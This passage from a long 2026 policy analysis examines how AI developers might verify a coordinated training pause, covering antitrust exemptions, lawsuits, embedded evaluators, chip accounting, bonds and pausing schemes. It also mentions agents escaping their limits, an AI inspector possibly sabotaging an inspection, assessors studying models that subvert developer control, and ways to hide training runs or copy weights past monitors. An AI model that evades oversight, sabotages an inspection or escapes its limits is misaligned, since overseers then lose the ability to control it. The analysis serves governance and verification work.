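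Earlier this year, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

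Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who disagrees with much of his party on AI regulation, was blunter, telling a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. On 30 September he repeated, "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

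In *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, Perlman (2026) reports that a top American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Felstead notes that the Justice Department and the FTC have opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration among competitors. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

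Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross defined thresholds. Each company would then be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

| Route | Who has to act | Would it cover an actual pause? | Would it stop customers' suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver for safety conversations | Federal agencies | No | No |
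| Business review letter | Justice Department | Yes, if the department approves the plan | No |
| Joint lobbying | Nobody; already lawful | No | Only suits over the lobbying itself |
| Section 708 agreement | The president or a delegate, and the attorney general | Probably | Mostly |
| Exemption by statute | Congress | Yes, if the text covers limits on development | Yes, if it covers private and state claims |
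| Legal duty to stop | Congress | Yes | Largely |

A waiver for conversations would mostly remove developers' excuse that the law prevents them from discussing terms. A pause itself would carry the same legal risk as before. A business review letter would help somewhat more if a company mainly feared government enforcement. Applying for one would also be a good test of sincerity, because the company would have to write down a specific plan for a pause.

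A section 708 agreement or an exemption could persuade a developer that already prefers a joint pause to racing but fears having to pay damages. In the hypothetical example above, protection from an $11.8 billion judgment turns a loss into a gain. Neither would persuade a developer that expects to profit more by racing while others stop, because it could still refuse. Only a duty to stop, with a large enough penalty and a way to detect violations, would change that developer's choice.

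An American antitrust exemption wouldn't bind other countries' enforcers, and Anthropic wants a pause that covers several countries. The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, including competition in technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. A joint pause would therefore need clearance from both EU and American authorities.

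### Contracts and shareholders

A training pause breaks few promises to customers, because existing models stay on sale, but a shutdown could break many more. Anthropic already faces a suit over its Claude Max subscriptions, which it advertised as offering 5 or 20 times as much use as a cheaper plan. According to Playtech's *Anthropic, dată în judecată pentru că și-ar fi indus în eroare abonații*, the plaintiffs say that the weekly allowance for one model was only about 3.5 or 6 times as large. In November a judge let some of their claims continue, including one for breach of contract. Subscribers who sue over a smaller allowance would probably also sue over a withdrawn model. Contracts often excuse a company that withdraws a product on a government's orders, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a private agreement with competitors is a much weaker excuse.

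Shareholders could sue a listed company over an abandoned safety promise, but breaking a promise isn't fraud in itself. They would have to show that the company misled them, for instance by making a promise its executives never intended to keep. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over general statements of principle. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Hewlett-Packard's shareholders couldn't sue over its code of ethics after the chief executive had broken it, because the code was aspirational. Amodei's promise not to bend to business pressure would probably be treated the same way. A promise to stop at a defined threshold would be easier to sue over, so securities law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

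Developers' exposure to shareholder suits varies. SpaceX went public on terms that prohibit investor class actions and steer disputes to arbitration and a Texas business court. Lawyers expect investors to challenge these terms, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*.

### Liability for not pausing

Hawley would rather make developers pay for the damage they cause than let them coordinate. He plans a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes but fail to create reasonable safeguards. At the September hearing, he argued that AI companies should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

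Liability reduces the reward for racing and requires no agreement between competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem. It could lead a developer to delay a risky model even while its rivals carried on. But it is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth and the victims of a large enough catastrophe might not be able to sue.

Four nonprofits are asking a court to impose a pause before a disaster occurs. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the suit relies on California's unfair competition law and accuses the companies of endangering public health and hindering people's use of their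 computers and other property. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models long enough for safety measures to catch up, and that they cite the companies' own warnings as evidence.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company thus face one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for failing to stop. The nonprofits have a difficult case because they are asking a state judge to halt much of an industry, largely over harm that hasn't happened yet. But if they won, five leading developers would have to stop at the same time without an agreement that an antitrust plaintiff could attack. A company that wanted its rivals to stop might therefore welcome part of what the nonprofits seek, although it would still have good reason to resist an order with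 no clear end.

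## How compliance could be checked

If a court ordered five developers to stop, each would want proof that the other four had obeyed, just as it would under an agreement. The proof they need depends on what they have to stop, because a large training run, capability research and a model in use leave very different traces.

### What would have to be shown

A large training run is the easiest violation to find because it needs so many chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. At that rate, a developer would need to run about 16,000 of them for six months to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Running that many uses a lot of power, and only a few companies make such chips.

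Research is harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. That corresponds to about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could complete in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer trying to advance the frontier would eventually have to test them on far more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

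A complete shutdown is the hardest commitment to prove. Anyone can see that a developer has stopped selling a model, but not that every copy is gone, since a copy can run on a small cluster without any researchers or sit unused on a drive.

Ordinary customer use could hide all three violations, because the chips that serve customers can also train models. Suppose a developer with a million H100s promises to stop training but keeps selling its products. It could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in six months by diverting only 1.6% of its computing time, so inspectors who accounted for 98% of that time could still miss the run. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, inspectors could leave almost 16% of the time unexplained and still rule out a violation. A higher limit is much easier to verify, but it lets developers train stronger models, and better algorithms keep making models trained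 within the limit more capable. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to disguise, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does for customers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei called embedding evaluators in companies the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. He wanted them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and to examine both its training process and its finished models.

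Anthropic has come closer to this than OpenAI. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

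METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

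METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was due to fund this work itself, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for a separate evaluation programme, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day it announced the programme, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard because it also helps its clients adopt Claude. David Sacks and other critics doubt METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

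OpenAI's programme, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gives four organisations much narrower assignments. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests for six weeks. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

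The assessors can see some material, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but OpenAI decides how much. It may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

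Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can request redactions of any non-public information. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and give an unredacted report to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

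According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have more legal power.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff in some cases | The regulator |
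| What they can see | Nearly everything a risk assessor sees, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Selected models, records and employees | The records they need, by law |
| What they can publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions | Their findings, with broader redactions and possible delays | Very little; they report to the regulator |
| Who pays | METR | Transluce takes no payment; the other terms are less clear | Mostly fees that banks must pay |
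| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic or METR | OpenAI or the assessor; the pilots are also short | The regulator |

Bank examiners also have more people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives his view some support. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers had only six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Still, a small team can find a lot if it knows where to look. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring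 and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR would probably notice if Anthropic broke a pause by starting a large pre-training run on its usual systems. Many employees would know about the run, and they are free to talk to METR about most of their work. METR might miss a run by a small team in a separate data centre, since nobody has asked it to account for all of Anthropic's chips. It would also have trouble judging whether capability research had stopped, because designing better architectures is a large part of that research and METR normally can't see the architecture.

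OpenAI's four assessors would probably not notice if OpenAI broke a pause, unless the violation fell within their narrow assignments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If one of them, Transluce, found a model that OpenAI had secretly trained during a pause, it could not publish its results because the model would be internal-only. OpenAI's rivals would therefore not learn of the violation, although the foundation's committee would.

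Delays in publication cause a similar problem. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but in a joint pause, every week of delay would add to a cheating developer's lead. An evaluator would therefore need the right to warn the other parties immediately, even if the full report came later.

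### Counting chips

Embedded evaluators can examine only what a developer shows them or what they come across. Finding an undisclosed project requires checks on the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could do this. It focuses on countries such as the United States and China, but many of the checks would also work on companies.

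Each party first declares what AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips, and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. This could begin immediately if the parties let inspectors in.

A count of declared chips doesn't reveal undeclared ones, so inspectors also need to follow chips from the factory and stop smuggling. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread one training run across several sites. Four sites with 4,000 H100s each could carry out the run described above. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would make the work much more expensive and could shorten how long an agreement lasts.

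Anthropic's chips are somewhat easier to count because it rents from Google and SpaceXAI, which also compete with it. Both companies know how many of their chips Anthropic rents and can probably see how much electricity those chips use, so an agreement could require them to confirm Anthropic's declaration. However, no single company can see all the chips Anthropic rents, and someone else would need to check the chips that Google and SpaceXAI use themselves.

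Chips could also report their own location. A set of servers in known places sends each chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. If someone extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place, so this method needs chips with better protection against tampering, or an extra processor beside existing ones.

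### Telling training from customer service

After locating the chips, inspectors have to find out what they are being used for. Electricity use shows that chips are busy, but they could be either training models or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could disguise one kind of work as another. Temporary access to a developer's code would help, because inspectors could then record what each kind of work looks like on those machines.

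Limiting the data that flows between groups of chips looks more promising. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a group of chips that serves customers mainly has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and allowing only a slow connection to the outside.

With assumed figures, a group that writes 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each sends out 0.4 megabytes a second, while a full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. Sending those updates once over a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take 23 days, and a training run needs many such exchanges. If the developer learned to compress the updates a thousandfold, one exchange would take about half an hour, which a developer willing to cheat slowly might accept. This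 method therefore becomes weaker as distributed training improves. Customers who want images or video would also need a faster connection.

The limit wouldn't stop research. A group of 128 H100s working alone for six months could perform only about 0.8% of 10²⁶ operations, but that is enough for about 800 experiments of the size that led to many past innovations.

The most thorough approach is to account for nearly all of the chips' time. The developer keeps a record of every job, and inspectors repeat a random sample to check that the results match. A small sample can be enough if a banned training run is spread over many jobs. If a developer disguises the run as 300 ordinary jobs and inspectors repeat 1% of all jobs, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 300. If the developer can fit the run into 30 jobs, the chance is only 26%. The developer also has to hand over a digital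 fingerprint of each record before it learns which jobs the inspectors will pick, because otherwise it could rewrite incriminating records.

Repeating a job means running the developer's code on the developer's data, so it would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code or the data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Attaching a secure processor to each chip could make such a data centre unnecessary. The processor would take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the chip could connect to. If someone tampered with the processor, it would destroy the chip. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

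They concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they allowed intrusive inspections in place of technology that didn't exist yet. Most of the methods they studied still needed years of development.

### Checking that research has stopped

Because small experiments are hard to detect, inspectors looking for banned research have to rely more on what people tell them. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance the frontier, which is few enough to interview. If there were 20,000 and each had two interviews a year, 50 inspectors could conduct them all by each doing four a day for 200 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

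Whistleblowers can report almost any kind of violation, including those an inspector wouldn't think to ask about. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whistleblowers are probably the only way for outsiders to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. The article was published in December 2025, before METR began working inside Anthropic, but its claim still holds for most developers.

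Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 64% with 50 people and under 10% with five. In Gan's model of two countries, the chance of timely discovery had to be above about 32%, so the larger project would be too risky and the smaller one might not be. As AI systems take over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and whistleblowers will become less useful for detecting them.

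Scher suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects using their information, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward could persuade even well-paid AI researchers, but they currently have good reasons to keep quiet. Transformer notes that most OpenAI employees can be dismissed at will and could lose valuable future payouts, and that the company's reporting channels run through its own legal team. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR's investigators, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking to the new assessors.

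At companies that admit to doing AI research, inspectors have more options. Scher proposes full-time auditors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their experiments in advance, and five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. Inspectors could also test the company's models for improvements that its declared work doesn't explain. This can reveal cheating even when nobody saw the research, but a developer could hide the improved model from the inspectors.

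AI systems that do research are easier to monitor than human researchers in one respect, because reading everything they write raises fewer legal and ethical objections. But anyone can copy them, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware, so inspectors who read every conversation in a declared data centre would still miss a copy running elsewhere.

None of these methods defines which research is banned, and Scher deliberately leaves that open. Safety researchers would keep working during a pause, and they use many of the same tools and chips as other researchers. Someone who learns why a model makes mistakes may also learn how to make it more capable. Without a precise rule, an auditor could watch an entire experiment and still not know whether it broke the agreement.

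Scher informally estimates that making such research a crime would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, mostly because people and companies usually obey the law. The estimate is speculative, but if it's roughly right, a legal ban would slow research far more than inspections alone. A voluntary agreement between companies would not have that advantage.

The table compares the main methods. "Ready" means that inspectors could begin without new technology if the parties gave them access.

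| Method | What it can show | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Where the declared chips are | Yes |
| Following chips from the factory | Whether chips are missing from the declarations | Partly; manufacturers and governments have to set it up early |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | No; needs better protection against tampering |
| Power monitoring | That chips are busy, and perhaps with what | Not reliably |
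| Limits on data flow | That separate groups of chips can't easily train a model together | Nearly; needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | Whether the developer's records are true | No; needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors | Whether a chip is doing its declared job | No; needs design, testing and installation |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and resident auditors | Large projects, and research that people know about | Yes |
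| AI review of code and records | Banned research in declared projects | No; the reviewing system has to be trustworthy |

### What inspection gives away

Developers object that inspectors could expose their most valuable secrets. A stolen copy of a model's weights would give a rival the whole model, but a training method might be even more valuable because the rival could use it to build the next model.

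This objection has already shaped the evaluators' terms. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff might take secrets to competitors, and as late as 5 October both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were considerably more open. Companies can evidently give up some secrecy when they want an arrangement to succeed.

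The parties also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having the developer's employees watch them work. The bar would do little harm, although it means that no single person can compare what both developers are doing. Supervision by employees would weaken verification much more, because few people would report a violation in front of a colleague. Anthropic has a better safeguard, which keeps the embedded team's work hidden even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

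Chip inspections expose less confidential information than embedded evaluators do. An inspector who counts chips learns how much compute a company has, but Anthropic disclosed a good deal about that to investors before its listing. Limits on data flow can work without access to code. Rerunning a computing job or reviewing code exposes far more, so most privacy designs concern these methods.

One approach is to have an AI system read all of a developer's code and tell inspectors only about violations. It could report, for example, that one file contained a banned training method, without showing anyone the file. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system was competent, that nobody could trick it, that it wasn't sabotaging the inspection, and that the developer had shown it everything. The recent incidents of agents escaping their limits make it hard to be confident that the system wouldn't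 sabotage the inspection.

Another approach uses a protected area inside the chip. This area runs only programs both sides have approved and hides the data from both of them. Some Nvidia chips already have this feature. It could let an outside evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, and confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. The chips may well be secure enough for an agreement between American companies, but probably not for one that includes China.

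Secrecy also limits what an honest evaluator can tell a developer's rivals. Anthropic regards details of its compute and training as commercially sensitive, but OpenAI would want to know them during a joint pause. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and during a pause that refusal would alarm the other developers.

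A simpler rule would have evaluators report, on a fixed schedule, only whether a company had kept to the agreed limits. Rivals would learn almost nothing about how the company builds its models, so protecting trade secrets would be a weak reason to reject the rule.

### Proving a shutdown

Customers could see that Fable 5 was gone, but a public withdrawal doesn't show that a developer has stopped using a model internally, perhaps to write code for its successor. An embedded evaluator with access to internal tools could probably confirm that internal use had stopped, because a model that many employees use is hard to hide from a colleague.

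Ruling out a hidden copy is much harder. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Holding it in memory would take about 25 H100 chips, or about seven if it were compressed to a quarter of its size. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, so a check designed to find large data centres could confirm that the public service had stopped and still miss a private copy.

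An inspector would also have to check systems outside the developer's buildings, because other companies host copies of some models. Amazon and Google, for example, offer Claude models through their cloud services. The agreement would need to specify whether it covered modified versions of a model and smaller models trained on its outputs, since these can have many of the same abilities.

Deleting a model's weights wouldn't prove compliance, because a developer can show inspectors that it has erased one copy but not that no others exist. Deletion would also make a mistaken shutdown irreversible and, in Anthropic's case, break a promise to preserve its models. A developer could instead encrypt the weights and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could restore the model alone. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, but it hasn't said that anyone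 else holds part of the key. Splitting the key would prove that nobody was running the encrypted copy, but it wouldn't rule out the use of other copies.

The best protection is to stop copies from spreading before a shutdown becomes necessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. The limits on data flow would also help, because a thief with a connection of one megabyte a second would need 23 days to copy two terabytes, which would give inspectors a good chance of noticing. Scher also raises the possibility of chips that run only approved models. If every powerful chip had such a lock, regulators could shut down every copy of a model by removing it from the approved list. Until then, a developer can prove that it has withdrawn a model from sale, and its evaluators can probably confirm that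 its staff no longer use it, but others have to trust its claim that no copy is running anywhere.

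## What would make a commitment binding

Inspectors can deter a developer from cheating only if it loses something when they catch it. Let *G* be what the developer would gain by breaking its promise, *q* the chance that inspectors catch it, and *L* what it would then lose. Keeping the promise is the better choice if

*q* × *L* ≥ *G*.

The penalty for breaking a commitment could be a fine, a damaged reputation, or the loss of a bond, which is money the developer hands over in advance. If the penalty is negligible, even perfect inspectors won't deter anyone.

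Suppose a developer could gain $30 billion by secretly training a new model during a six-month joint pause. Part of that gain would come from avoiding the cost of the pause, which might be about $16 billion for a company like Anthropic, and the rest from taking customers from its rivals. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching the developer, the bond must be at least $60 billion to deter cheating. The bond also costs honest developers money, because their money earns less in a bond than in the business. The table assumes it earns 10 percentage points a year less.

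| Chance of detection | Bond needed | Cost of posting it for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $120 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $60 billion | $3 billion |
| 75% | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| 90% | $33 billion | $1.7 billion |

The first improvements in monitoring are worth the most. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% saves each developer $3 billion, while raising it from 75% to 90% saves only $0.3 billion.

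Fast detection also reduces the bond needed. If rivals can respond before a cheating developer profits, the developer loses the $30 billion gain as well as the bond, so a $30 billion bond is enough at a 50% chance of detection. But if inspectors had a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer, the $60 billion bond needed without fast detection would have to rise to about $67 billion, and every honest developer would expect to lose $3.3 billion to mistakes.

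With about $211 billion in cash after its listing, Anthropic could post any of these bonds. OpenAI, which has to keep raising money, would struggle to do so. But if winning the race is worth enough, any bond will be too small. If a developer expected to gain $500 billion by cheating, and inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the bond would have to be $1 trillion, half of Anthropic's market value. *Coordinated Pausing*, GovAI's 2023 scheme, suggests penalties that grow with a developer's revenue. That could deter a company that cheats to sell more, but not one that expects to become too powerful for anyone to fine.

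### Giving hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who want others to trust them benefit from being easy to punish. A company can borrow money partly because its lenders can sue it. Schelling also noted that ancient rulers exchanged hostages, and even spies, so that each side could trust the other. A bond that an AI developer forfeits if it breaks its commitment serves the same purpose as a hostage, and an evaluator embedded in the company works much like an exchanged spy.

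In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business contracts and warned that whoever holds a valuable hostage may invent an excuse to keep it. The best hostage therefore matters a great deal to the giver and little to the holder.

Model weights fail this test badly because rivals would want them. Money passes only if rivals don't receive it, since otherwise they would profit from accusing one another. A forfeited bond could instead go to the Treasury or a fund for safety research. Compute is a harder case. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and enforce them by restricting computing power. Anthropic depends on rented chips, so losing them would hurt it severely, but the loss would also rid two of its suppliers, Google and SpaceX, of a competitor.

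Developers alone may be unable to create a bond large enough to deter cheating. If inspectors might miss the cheating, the bond must exceed what the cheater gains, but American courts generally refuse to enforce the part of a bond that exceeds the loss the breach caused. A private penalty would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A law that set the bond and named its holder would solve both problems.

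### What starts a pause

An if-then commitment ties a developer's precautions to what its own models can do. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development until they are ready. Karnofsky later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

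In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't even keep the model. Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers use easier tests and act when a model comes near the tripwire.

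The rule is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing about when the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks the danger is imminent expects to need safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is remote expects to need little more than testing. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary commitments would work as prototypes for regulation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies. The nine included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and none was Chinese.

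An if-then commitment doesn't depend on what rivals do, so a developer can adopt one without verifying anything about them. But it gives the developer no protection if rivals race ahead, and the main penalty for dropping it is criticism. Anthropic dropped its pause clause in February and still sold shares above its proposed price range in November, so the reputational loss was bearable for at least one leading company.

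*Coordinated Pausing* extends the trigger to other developers. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
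4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, and improves its safeguards, ideally under a third party's supervision.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

A scheme in which one developer's failed test also stops its rivals gives developers some of the assurance that an if-then commitment lacks. But a leader could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a follower could do so to catch up. The scheme also stops work on "similar" models without defining them, so developers would argue about which of their projects had to stop.

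A pause that limits developers to small models does not fully prevent progress. Developers could keep inventing better methods and apply them all at once when the pause ended. The resulting jump in capability might be more dangerous than steady progress.

### Who has to join, and who enforces it

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a pausing scheme. In the first and weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract, monitor one another, and pay penalties for breaches, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. In the third, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which may notify the others of a failed test and decides when everyone may resume. In the fourth, the law requires tests and pauses, and a regulator imposes fines and decides when work can restart.

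A contract is less binding than it looks, because a developer can usually break it and pay the penalty. GovAI favours the shared auditor as a compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, although it wants legal requirements eventually. In 2023 it thought only ARC Evals could do the job. ARC Evals has since become METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This puts METR in a better position than anyone to act as a shared auditor, but neither company has publicly agreed to pause when METR finds a problem at the other.

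In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The signatories were two legislators from New York, two from Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California. They wanted the framework to be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties", and to last until safety progress had demonstrably overtaken capabilities progress.

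The legislators thought AI was advancing faster than governments could act, so they did not want to wait for a law. But they proposed no speed limit, penalty or minimum number of participants. Their request gives companies political cover but no legal protection. Fifteen days later, subscribers sued four developers, alleging that they had made the kind of agreement the legislators requested.

Researchers could also slow development without their employers' consent. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes that each researcher promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab make the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would verify their employment and publish a running total for each lab under a code name. It would reveal the researchers'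 names only if the pledge took effect.

This design has the same conditional logic as the offer Anthropic made a month later, but its condition is much easier to check, and nobody has to walk out alone. But the proposal leaves *N* and *K* open, and its author was not in a position to organise it. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor.

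The condition that every lab take part would be the hardest to meet. The July statement on pacing had at least 62 signatories from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. If they all took the pledge, they would satisfy an *N* of 50 at those companies. But the proposal also includes xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, where there is no sign of similar support. Signing a statement is also much easier than giving up months of work, and researchers who pledged but kept working would face no penalty except embarrassment once the names came out. A walkout will also slow development less as AI takes over more of the research.

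### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most powerful signatories of these arrangements. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

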